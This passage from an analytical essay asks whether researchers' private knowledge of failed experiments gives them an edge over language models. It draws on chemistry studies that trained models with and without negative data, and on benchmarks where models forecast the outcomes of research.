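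To test whether this could be detected from the text, they used software from arXiv, the website where physicists post papers before publication. The software flags doubtful submissions by their vocabulary and writing style. In the year to July 2015, it had flagged 88% of the physics submissions that it could process and that moderators then rejected. But it did not flag Weber's paper. It also did not flag a 1989 paper that reported signals from an exploding star, although the star would have had to turn 2,400 times the Sun's mass into gravitational waves to produce them.

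The software is a poor substitute for someone who has read everything, because it used only the text of each paper, and the rest of the literature contains more clues. By August 2015, Weber's paper had eight citations on Google Scholar. Three came from Collins's writing about it, one from a journalist's popular book and one from Weber's wife, the astronomer Virginia Trimble. A reader who saw that such an important claim had only three ordinary citations in 19 years could guess what specialists thought of it. The 1989 paper had 67 citations, but a leading journal had published a critique of it, and a 2008 reanalysis that supported it had been cited only once, in a footnote to a doctoral thesis.

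Citation counts can mislead. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which set off the scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, had 2,142 citations, though Google Scholar also marked it as retracted. A 1978 acoustics paper was harder for a reader to judge. It had appeared in a respected journal and had been cited steadily, 93 times in all. Reyes-Galindo cited it as a young physicist, with the approval of a senior co-author who had published in the field. An anonymous referee told them to use another reference because the paper came out of a "silly polemic" from the 1970s.

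This is only one referee's opinion, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. If the referee was right, the warning was written down, but in a confidential report. Some journals and several large machine-learning conferences now publish their reviews, and models can learn from those. So the argument is strongest for minor matters that insiders consider settled and nobody has bothered to refute in public. Collins and colleagues expect systems with more information to discriminate better than arXiv's software did.

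Results that specialists ignore can also turn out to be correct. Physics Today's *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?*, a review of a book by Collins, contrasts Weber with Raymond Davis Jr. Davis detected only about a third of the neutrinos that theorists expected from the Sun, and for years many physicists suspected the experiment was wrong. His measurement was right, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2002. A newcomer who picked up the insiders' doubts in 1975 would have learned to distrust a correct result.

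### How many failures a researcher hears about

Nobody seems to have counted the failed attempts that researchers hear about privately, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. This one assumes a researcher who works in a group with nine colleagues and goes to two conferences a year for forty years. An attempt counts only if the researcher learns both what someone tried and what happened, so "the cells died again" would not count. The estimate excludes the researcher's own failures.

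| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts per colleague per year | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Share the researcher hears about in enough detail | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Heard from nine colleagues per year | 11 | 54 | 216 |
| Heard at two conferences per year | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Total per year | 15 | 70 | 248 |
| Total over forty years | 600 | 2,800 | 9,900 |

The middle figure for conferences may be too high, since fewer than a fifth of the managers in Schrader's study received ten or more requests from other firms in a year. The total is also based on the assumption that no two people report the same failure.

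ArXiv received 100,904 submissions in the year to July 2015. If each contained one result and the number stayed constant for forty years, a model could be trained on about 4 million results, or more than 1,400 for every failure in the middle column. In the high column, the ratio is about 400 to one. The real gap is wider because arXiv covers only some sciences.

But most of those papers are irrelevant to any one researcher's work. Suppose 500 a year are relevant, and 9% of those mainly report null results, as in the first TESS cohort. The researcher could then read about 45 failures a year in print and would hear about 70 in private. On the low assumptions, the researcher could read about three times as many failures as they would hear about. So it is plausible, though far from certain, that specialists hear about more failures in their own area than they could read about.

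### Why a few well-aimed reports can be worth more

People usually ask for know-how when they are about to use it. In one of von Hippel's examples, an aerospace engineer who was struggling to make a part precisely enough from a new composite material called a contact at a rival firm. The firm had already experimented with mould designs and processing temperatures, and the contact explained what had worked. A paper on composites might not have covered that part. A user can also ask a language model about a specific part, but the model can't draw on the rival's trials unless someone has recorded them where it can use them.

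A few private reports can also correct a large but biased literature. In the opening section's invented example, a method that works 10% of the time appears from published papers to work 64% of the time. If a researcher learns that ten acquaintances tried the method and nine failed, that is strong evidence against the published figure. The chance of at least nine failures in ten tries would be less than 0.1% if the true rate were 64%, compared with about 74% if it were 10%. Ten reports are therefore enough to show that something is wrong with the published figure, even if it is based on many papers.

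This works only if the ten reports are a fair and independent sample, and gossip often isn't. People may retell spectacular failures but forget dull successes, or blame the method for their own mistakes. If all ten reports come from members of one laboratory who used the same bad batch of cells, they amount to one report, though a listener can ask about the batch in conversation.

### Who hears, and for how long

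Trading favours works against people who have little to offer. The managers in von Hippel's study considered which firms could give them something useful in return, and a new doctoral student or a small laboratory in an unfashionable place often can't offer that. Moving conferences online may make this worse. In the Physics Today interview, Collins said that remote meetings work reasonably well for people who already know one another, but science depends on trust built face to face. His surveys during the pandemic were small, but respondents seemed to lose confidence in remote contact over the first six months.

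Comparing a model with "human researchers" as a group can be misleading because researchers' access is so uneven. On the table's low assumptions, a poorly connected researcher hears of 15 failures a year and may be hardly better off than a reader of journals. The well-connected specialist in the high column hears of more than 16 times as many.

The totals also include reports that researchers have since forgotten. If a researcher hears 70 reports a year and forgets half of what they remember every five years, the number they remember levels off at about 500, however long their career. Researchers probably forget the details first. They may remember for decades that a colleague "tried that and it didn't work", but forget the temperature, supplier or dose that would show whether it is worth trying again.

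## Models trained with and without failed experiments

Laboratory notebooks record temperatures and doses that researchers forget, and a computer model can learn from these records. To measure how much failed experiments affect a model's predictions, researchers can train one model with them and another without, then compare the two on new experiments. Most such work comes from chemistry, where a short list of ingredients and conditions describes an experiment fairly well.

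### What a record of successes leaves open

Suppose chemists have published 24 successful runs of a reaction, eight each at 100, 120 and 140 °C, and none at 160 °C. Either the reaction fails at 160 °C or nobody has tried it. If chemists made ten attempts at every temperature they tried, their notebooks would contain these failures:

| Temperature | Published successes | Failures if 160 °C does not work | Failures if nobody tried 160 °C |
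|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 120 °C | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 140 °C | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 160 °C | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The published runs contain the same 24 successes whether or not the reaction works at 160 °C, so a model trained on them can't learn which is true. It could fit its data perfectly by predicting that every reaction succeeds. Including a few failed runs at 160 °C would be enough to correct this. If the reaction worked 80% of the time at that temperature, three runs in a row would fail less than 1% of the time.

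A record of successes also fails to separate how well a method works from how often chemists try it. If chemists publish every success, the number of published successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. A solvent tried 60 times with a 50% success rate appears in 30 reports, while one tried ten times with a 90% success rate appears in nine. A model that ranked solvents by their number of reports would recommend the worse one.

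### Old notebooks against chemists' judgement

The chemistry experiments from 2016 to 2022 used small models, mostly built for one kind of reaction, which lacked the general knowledge that a large language model gets from text. The experiments are dated, but they are still useful because their training data were simple enough to compare.

Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* describes the best-known early test, which a team at Haverford College in Pennsylvania published in 2016. The team collected nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work in the chemist Alexander Norquist's laboratory, many of them failures recorded only in old notebooks. Each reaction was meant to grow crystals of a vanadium selenite, a solid made of vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic ingredient. The team described each reaction by almost 300 properties and trained a support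 vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups, to separate the reactions that had worked from those that hadn't.

The team then tried organic ingredients that nobody had used for this purpose. The conditions the model chose produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those the chemists chose.

This test compared a model with people, so it doesn't show how much the failures contributed. The model might have done better only because it could weigh 300 properties at once. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* (2021), a conference talk about this line of work, reported that leaving out the failed experiments made the models overconfident, which is consistent with the temperature example.

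The result bears on the supposed human advantage because the chemists had their own experience as well as the notebooks, yet had no lead over a model that could also use the notebooks. By converting the model into a flowchart, the team formed three new hypotheses about which conditions suit which ingredients. They also learned that polarizability, a measure of how easily a molecule's electric charge shifts, mattered in a way they had not expected.

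### Notebooks record habits too

A notebook records failures only from experiments that someone chose to run. Some of the same researchers examined those choices in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019), a study of a related family of crystals built from metal oxides and amines (organic molecules containing nitrogen). A public database held 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 different amines. The 70 most common amines, 17% of the total, appeared in 79% of the structures. In 557 reactions from the laboratory's own notebooks, the chemists had worked almost entirely at pH 8, following an earlier published report.

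Jia and colleagues tested whether chemists favour certain amines because those amines work best. They chose 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare in the database or missing from it. They ran about ten reactions with each, 548 in total, and picked the acidity and the amount of amine at random within sensible limits. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). That difference could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that the popular amines were better.

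They then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 of the random ones, and tested both on 110 new reactions. The best model trained on human choices predicted 69% of the outcomes correctly, and the best one trained on random choices predicted 79%. Only 41 of the new reactions succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on human choices did little better than that, and it missed more than half of the successes.

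The test favoured the model trained on random reactions, because the 110 new reactions were random too. Jia and colleagues also ran experiments where only one of the two models predicted success. For two amines, each model made some such predictions, and the model trained on human-selected reactions was right in 16 of 20 cases, against 12 of 20 for the other. For six more amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one of its suggestions worked for each of the six.

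Both training sets included failures, so the study doesn't measure what failures add. It does suggest they are less useful when they all come from the same narrow range of conditions. An AI system trained on a laboratory's complete notebooks would therefore still have gaps for conditions the laboratory never tried. A chemist's experience has the same gaps, since it comes from the same habits.

### Ten thousand published reactions and the most popular solvent

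If published successes mostly reflect popularity, collecting more of them should not help much. *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022) tested this on the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a very common way of joining two carbon-based fragments. The researchers trained models on more than 10,000 published examples to predict the best conditions for each pair of fragments. The models did little better than recommending whatever chemists used most often, even when they had to choose only a solvent and a base. More advanced neural networks did not solve the problem.

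The solvent example would lead us to expect this result, but it has another possible explanation. If several solvents work about equally well, chemists may choose whichever is on the shelf, and there is no best solvent to predict. The study could not test whether failures would have improved the models, because it had no comparable collection of failures to add.

Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2022, in work that Bisht and colleagues summarise. For each of four reaction types, they first used 37,000 to 190,000 published reactions to try to predict yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction gives. The average errors were 15% or more, whereas models trained on experiments that varied the conditions systematically had errors of roughly 5%.

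They then deliberately degraded good data to see which feature of the literature made predictions worse. When they gave the training data the same mix of successes and failures as the published record, the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49, and the drop was larger for smaller training sets. When they made the data repeat one reagent over and over, as the literature does, errors rose by about 30%. A few thousand varied examples improved predictions substantially.

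This is the best evidence in the group that missing failures harm a model, because the researchers deliberately changed the mix of outcomes. It also supports the earlier calculation that ten private reports could expose a bias in a large literature. But these models had to learn nearly everything from the reaction data, and missing failures may do less harm to a language model trained on chemistry textbooks.

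### A language model that learned from wrong products

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used a language model built only for chemistry and trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents to predict a reaction's product from its ingredients. The team wanted to improve its predictions for a narrow family of reactions that attach a new atom or group to a ring-shaped molecule. Positive examples gave the product that forms, while negative examples gave a plausible product that does not, such as one with a bromine atom in the wrong place on the ring.

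The usual approach, fine-tuning, trains the model further on correct examples. To use the negative examples as well, the team first trained a simple classifier to separate successful reactions from unsuccessful ones. The language model then generated products, the classifier scored how likely each was to be right, and training adjusted the language model towards products with higher scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of correct answers.

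| Training method | With 22 successes | With 220 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes only | 54.9% correct | 68.5% correct |
| Reinforcement learning with 748 negative examples added | 58.6% correct | 63.2% correct |

When successes were scarce, the method that used negative examples outperformed ordinary fine-tuning by 3.6 percentage points, or about six more correct predictions on the 164 test reactions. It did worse when successes were plentiful. Adding 198 successes improved ordinary fine-tuning by 13.6 points, so each success helped far more than a negative example. Because the comparison changes the training method as well as the data, it is hard to say how much the negative examples contributed by themselves.

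IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* describes the improvement as over 10%. This appears to be relative to the model's score of 52.9% before any further training. The gain over that score is just under 6 percentage points.

The team generated all 748 negative examples instead of taking them from failed experiments in notebooks. IBM Research explains that the original dataset had no negative examples, and that they were easy to generate because this type of reaction has only a few possible wrong products. The main experiment therefore shows that a model can benefit from failures that chemists work out from published successes, but it isn't evidence for the value of private records.

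Toniato and colleagues ran a second test on real data from laboratories that had screened many combinations of catalysts and conditions. They counted a reaction as a failure if it yielded 1% or less of the product. When few successes were available, adding the failures to the training data raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the data used to tune the model, and from 42.7% to 44.1% on a separate test. With all the successes available, the gain was 1.4 points.

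Training on failures can also make a model worse. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) trained a language model on chats in which people taught robots new tasks. Adding the failed chats to the successful ones reduced its performance, even though the model also learned to predict whether each chat had succeeded. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to produce more failed chats, leaving it fewer good ones to choose from. Training a language model on old notebooks would pose the same difficulty, because such models learn by imitating their data.

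### Language models rarely suggest that nothing will happen

General-purpose language models were trained on far more text than the chemistry models, but most of it comes from the same filtered literature. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether that filter affects the ideas models propose. They extracted the background and open question, but not the authors' hypotheses, from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses from this material, and 6,749 scientists rated ideas generated from their own papers.

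Bao and colleagues' main finding about failure came from using an automatic classifier to count null hypotheses, which propose that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Human authors rarely proposed them, and every model did so even less often, including two that could search the web. The abstract states that no model spontaneously proposed null hypotheses, but the paper's results describe them as rare.

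Bao and colleagues attribute the pattern to publication bias, since models seldom encounter null results in print. This is plausible, but the comparison was not quite fair to the models. They were given only the background, while the human hypotheses came from finished papers, where some authors may have settled on a null hypothesis after getting a null result. Asking a model for a research idea may also imply a preference for one with an effect. The newest of the 26 models date from 2025, so the pattern may have changed since.

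Bao and colleagues also argue that a model cannot recover what nobody recorded by reasoning over the published literature. This is true of a particular failed experiment that left no trace in any text. But a model doesn't need such a record to propose that A has no effect on B. It only needs to think of denying that A has an effect. The shortage of null hypotheses is therefore better evidence of what models tend to propose than of what they could work out if asked.

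The ratings are more informative about research taste. Bao and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to pick the better of two ideas. In biology, it agreed with the scientist about which idea was more novel in 69% of pairs, more feasible in 62% and more likely to be true in 67%, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time, although that was a different task. The scientists spent about 15 minutes each on the survey on average, or roughly 1,700 hours in total, which is little time for passing on some of their taste. But the model learned to predict opinions rather than results, and the scientists tended to favour ideas that resembled their own.

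### How large is the null result gap?

Some researchers expect AI systems to make the bias in the literature worse. Chauhan starts from the gap between claimed and actual success described earlier, called the null result gap and written Δ:

Δ = P(presented as successful, given that it is published) − P(true or replicates, given that it is published)

The estimates are 0.56 for psychology, 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan then supposes that an AI system does research in three stages (retrieving papers, generating a hypothesis from them and evaluating the result) and that each stage multiplies the bias by some factor. With factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, the three stages together multiply the bias by 2.18.

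| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology studies that replicate | 36% | Measured in a project that repeated 100 studies |
| Psychology hypotheses presented as successful | 92% | Assumed, though close to the 96% that Scheel and colleagues counted |
| Gaps in drug discovery and cancer biology | 0.60 and 0.35 | Rough estimates based on replication projects |
| Retrieval factor | 1.4 | Assumed, citing the lower publication rate of null results |
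| Generation factor | 1.3 | Assumed, citing tests in which AI summaries overgeneralised 26–73% of the time |
| Evaluation factor | 1.2 | Assumed, citing AI judges' preference for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first |

Nobody has measured the three factors in a working AI research system, as Chauhan acknowledges. The evidence for them also fits poorly. The lower publication rate of null results helps create the gap, so using it again for retrieval risks counting it twice. A judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is a flaw, but it doesn't favour positive results.

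Chauhan tries lower factors and still gets an amplification of 1.33 to 1.52. This check is limited because the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, which excludes any system that reduces the bias, for instance by searching for failed replications before it proposes anything.

The gap of 0.56 also cannot double and remain a gap of the same kind. If an AI system presented every published psychology hypothesis as successful, and 36% held up, the gap would be 0.64, only 1.14 times the original. Chauhan multiplies 0.56 by 2.18 to get 1.22 and explains that this is an index, not a probability, but it is then unclear what has doubled. The gap is a useful measure where both of its inputs are known, while the 2.18 illustrates how biases could compound.

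### Can a model work out what failed?

The written record contains more about failure than a count of null results suggests. Machine-learning papers often include ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time and report how much worse it performs. Chemistry papers often list the conditions that gave poor yields before the authors found good ones. A limitations section may state where a method stops working. In the temperature example, one sentence saying that the product breaks down above 150 °C would be as useful as the ten failed runs.

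The published record also includes mediocre yields. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* found that reported yields for this common method of attaching nitrogen to carbon rings were skewed towards high values, but that the median in journals has gradually fallen. Until 2014 the median in patents was 20–30% lower than in journals. Training a model on patents as well as papers may therefore expose it to more mediocre results than a reader of journals sees.

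Researchers can use theory to fill some of the remaining gaps, as Toniato and colleagues did when they generated wrong products. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* describes researchers similarly constructing negative examples to make up for the lack of low-yield reactions in databases. According to *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, generated failures can help models predict which molecules will react, and those models can then identify likely failures for automated equipment to check. In *Machine Learning Yield Prediction from NiCOlit*, Schleinitz, Langevin and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on published nickel-catalysed reactions failed on unfamiliar cases, but that adding chemical knowledge gave fair predictions from little data.

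Inferring failure from a lack of publications is much riskier. If several groups publish on a method and then stop, the method may have disappointed them, or they may have run out of money. Researchers in the registry study by Ensinck and Lakens gave mostly practical reasons for not sharing their results. A model that treated rare or missing amines as failures would have been wrong about at least 21 of the 28 that Jia and colleagues tested.

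Models may also overlook failures that are in the record. Chauhan cites a test in which an older model, ChatGPT-4o-mini, wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or raised other serious concerns. None of the reports mentioned these problems. Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and Li in which language models doing simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues attribute this to a literature that leaves out abandoned projects. To test this explanation, someone would have to train a similar model on records of abandoned projects and see whether it dropped hypotheses at better times.

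Bisht and colleagues suggest using scientific simulators to produce failures for training. Simulators could supply far more examples than any notebook, but only of failures that follow from the physics or chemistry they model. Toniato and colleagues could generate examples with bromine atoms in the wrong positions because chemists know which positions are possible. Nobody could have used a rule like that to discover that several suppliers were selling antibodies that barely worked.

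## Tests of whether models can predict results they have not read

Researchers can ask a model to predict results it cannot have read and compare its answers with those of experts. This tests how well it judges experiments without knowing about bad antibodies and other unrecorded failures. If unwritten experience were indispensable, a text-trained model should do clearly worse than people who have it. If the model does as well as they do, the experience either adds little for that kind of experiment or has a substitute in text. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the cause could be missing experience or bad reasoning. Researchers can help distinguish the two by giving the model records of past experiments and measuring how much it improves.

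### Altered abstracts and simulated survey respondents

An early attempt was BrainBench, a neuroscience test from 2024. According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, BrainBench's makers had a language model rewrite the results in published abstracts but leave the background and methods unchanged. The task was to tell the original from the altered version, and they reported that models did better than human experts. But the task seems to have been easy, since even a small model with 7 billion parameters scored above 80% after some extra training. An abstract builds up to its result, so a reader can sometimes spot the altered version because the ending no longer fits, a clue that someone planning an experiment doesn't have.

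In a more realistic test, a group of social scientists collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer each version of a survey as such a sample would, and took the difference between the simulated answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results don't explain it. In a separate set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

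GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, which a correlation doesn't show. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 for effects of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly, though each is double the true value. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study around a prediction twice as large as the true effect would recruit a quarter of the people required.

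Survey experiments are about as favourable to a text-trained model as any experiment could be. They measure how people respond to words, a subject the model has read a great deal about, and running them takes no manual skill.

### A hypothesis that took two days instead of ten years

A more famous success came in biology. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several copies of a language model search the literature, propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them. A group at Imperial College London asked it how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in many species of bacteria, a question the group had already answered but not published. Cf-PICIs are stretches of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and can build their own protein shells.

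The system proposed that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which would let cf-PICIs enter a wider range of hosts. This hypothesis matched the group's experimental results. Gottweis and colleagues contrast the two days the system took with the group's roughly ten years of research.

The comparison makes the system look better than it was, because the ten years included discovering the puzzle and doing the experiments that confirmed the answer, while the system was given the puzzle and did not have to confirm its answer. The system also listed other ideas, including one about shells interacting with bacterial membranes, and a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer.

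Earlier papers also contained most of the answer. In 2023 the Imperial group had published evidence that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, which left only the hypothesis that they could use tails from phages of different species. That hypothesis was useful, but a well-read outsider could have reached it without private knowledge. The case is good evidence that a model can connect published clues, but weak evidence that it can do without unpublished ones. It is also a single success, with no count of how often the system would fail on similar questions.

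### Specialists who did no better than a coin

AI research allows larger tests, because a finished experiment usually ends in a score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* gives the forecaster a research goal and descriptions of two competing methods. The forecaster must predict which method does better on more of the benchmarks, the standard tests used in the original paper. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1 picked the winner 77% of the time after it was fine-tuned on older pairs and given a search tool restricted to older papers.

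The comparison with people covers only 45 pairs, a harder selection from language-processing research. Five specialists judged each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best specialist for each topic after seeing the scores would give 27 correct (60%). The system beat these best specialists by two pairs, which could easily be luck.

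The specialists' score is more informative than the system's. They had written 18.6 papers each on average, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging, yet as a group they did no better than chance. Any unpublished failures they had seen did not help them here. But they spent only about nine minutes on each pair, working from a summary. Researchers deciding whether to spend three months on an idea would probably read more, ask colleagues and run a small test.

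Models without the extra training also scored near 50%. To score, a model had to give the same correct answer when the two ideas swapped places, so flipping a coin each time would score only 25%. Fine-tuning still made a large difference, and later work found the same. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took their pairs from public leaderboards. Their fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without that training. All of those outcomes were already public, so some of what looks like missing experience is in the written record, but models made poor use of it until someone turned it into questions with answers for training.

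Because published pairs leave out ideas that researchers dropped early, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* also uses unpublished ideas, half from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The paper's prediction system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair set a new idea against an existing baseline, so always picking the baseline might also have done well if most of the new ideas failed.

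### From half the variance to 70% of the best gain

To decide whether an idea is worth a week of computing, a researcher needs to know how much better it is than the alternative, not just that it is better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict scores. They took eight old competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model, and started from a middling solution to each. Three language models proposed changes and carried them out. Five models then predicted the new score from the old code, the idea and the exact edit. Excluding failed runs left 269 ideas.

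The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Opus 5.5 also correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas.

Bansal and colleagues convert R² into something more useful, the share of the best idea's gain that a researcher would get by running the model's favourite. The steps are:

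- Take the square root of R² to get the correlation between predictions and outcomes. For Opus 5.5, this is 0.7.
- Assume that predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves. An idea that the model rates two standard deviations above average will then, on average, turn out to be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average.
- With 16 ideas to choose from, the top-rated one will typically be about 1.77 standard deviations above average in the model's ratings. Its expected real gain is 0.7 × 1.77, or about 1.24.
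- The idea that is really the best of the 16 will also typically be about 1.77 above average. The model's favourite therefore gets 1.24 ÷ 1.77, or 70%, of the best idea's gain, with both measured from the average idea.

A mediocre-sounding R² can thus be valuable to someone who has to pick one idea from many. But the 70% figure is only a rough guide. It pools eight tasks, whereas a researcher chooses within one, and Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.39 on identifying dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying toxic comments. The same formula would give 62% and 97% for those two tasks. Real outcomes also don't follow a bell curve closely, since most ideas barely changed the score. And half the ideas came from asking a model for plausible changes that would make the score worse. A researcher's shortlist contains only ideas that somebody hopes will work, which are probably harder to tell apart.

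One proposal for the dog-breed task was to make the starting classifier's penalty on large weights ten times stronger. GPT-6 Astra had proposed this as a change that would lower the score, and Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

Users should shrink the five models' forecasts, as they should GPT-4's forecasts of survey effects, because the real changes were smaller on average than the models predicted. Dividing Opus 5.5's R² by the slope of its fitted line (0.49 ÷ 0.61) gives 0.80, so a predicted change of one standard deviation came with a real change of about 0.8 on average. For the other four models the figure is between 0.62 and 0.72. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that all five models underestimate the size of changes, because the best model predicted a change of only about 1.2 standard deviations for an idea with a real effect of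 two. This is misleading, because a sensible forecaster who is unsure will always predict less than the extremes. Users need to know the average real change that follows a given prediction.

No human took the test, so it can't show whether experienced engineers would have known about the penalty.

### The same hardware, with experts and models in charge

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes human experts and measures more than one-off predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, that have no solutions online. The person or model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI system, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

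The measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach some score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human baseline. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

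Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This means, roughly, that it needed 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, and the expert's pay accounted for most of the difference.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that AI research requires private experience. The experts had worked inside leading laboratories and had presumably seen many experiments fail there, yet they did not outperform the models on problems that were new to both. But the margin is uncertain, since multipliers varied enormously from task to task. The benchmark also compares the newest models with the experts indirectly, by comparing the new model with an older one and the older one with the experts, so errors in either comparison affect the result.

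The experts were better at one thing, allowing for random variation in the score. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. The leader of the Glasgow sapphire group named similar patience as the main lesson from Moscow. People pick up this sort of habit from experience, but it can be described in a sentence, so someone could tell the model about it.

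Feedback may account for much of the models' success. The models received a score for every proposal, so they could make up for missing experience by learning from the scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice data for four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never tried these versions, so their performance might have dropped as much.

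TasteVal includes a separate forecasting test. For each of 1,173 experiments, models saw the earlier experiments in the run, with their scores, and predicted the next score. The error measure divides each miss by the typical change between that run's previous scores. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.61. Because training and scoring vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21. The best models' error is about halfway between these two figures. They have improved much more slowly on this test than on the main test, so the ability to foresee results can't be the whole reason they now use computing time so well.

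### What a file of past experiments is worth

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured what a model would gain from seeing other people's unpublished trials, which none of the tests above did. They assembled 2,653 records of their own experiments, which had used 171,862 hours on H100 chips and cost about $516,000 at their assumed rate of $3 an hour. Each record gives the starting setup, the exact change and the resulting gain or loss.

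The records come from nine research environments, each a particular model or system with a fixed starting recipe, budget and scoring method. In each test, Claude Opus 5 read the setup and a proposed change, then predicted the gain, once with only its general knowledge and once with past records in its prompt. Nobody retrained it, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the records.

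The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the candidates matches the real one. Wang and colleagues also simulated a researcher who could afford to run only three of 16 candidates, and measured how far the best of those three fell short of the best of the 16. The last two columns below show what share of the shortfall from picking at random the model avoided.

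| Environment | Records supplied | Rank correlation without records | With records | Shortfall avoided without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model from scratch | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 79% | 95% |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 71% | 96% |
| Improving a model's mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 45% | 67% |
| Improving a model's coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 47% | 80% |
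| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 16% | 41% |

On average, the records raised the rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. When the model chose experiments, general knowledge alone avoided about half of the shortfall, and adding the records raised that to about three-quarters. A model that has only read the literature can therefore already judge fairly well which experiments in this field are promising.

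Neither a better model nor more reasoning effort made up for the missing records. In the first environment, 13 models had rank correlations between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

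Looking up similar cases accounts for part of this. A simple method that finds the most similar past changes and predicts their typical result scored 0.78 in the first environment, well above Opus 5 without records. In the coding environment, which had only 34 records, the same method scored 0.29, while Opus 5 rose from 0.48 to 0.62 with them. A language model can apparently learn something from a few dozen trials that are not close matches. A person could remember that many, so this also fits the earlier suggestion that a few well-chosen private reports can be very useful.

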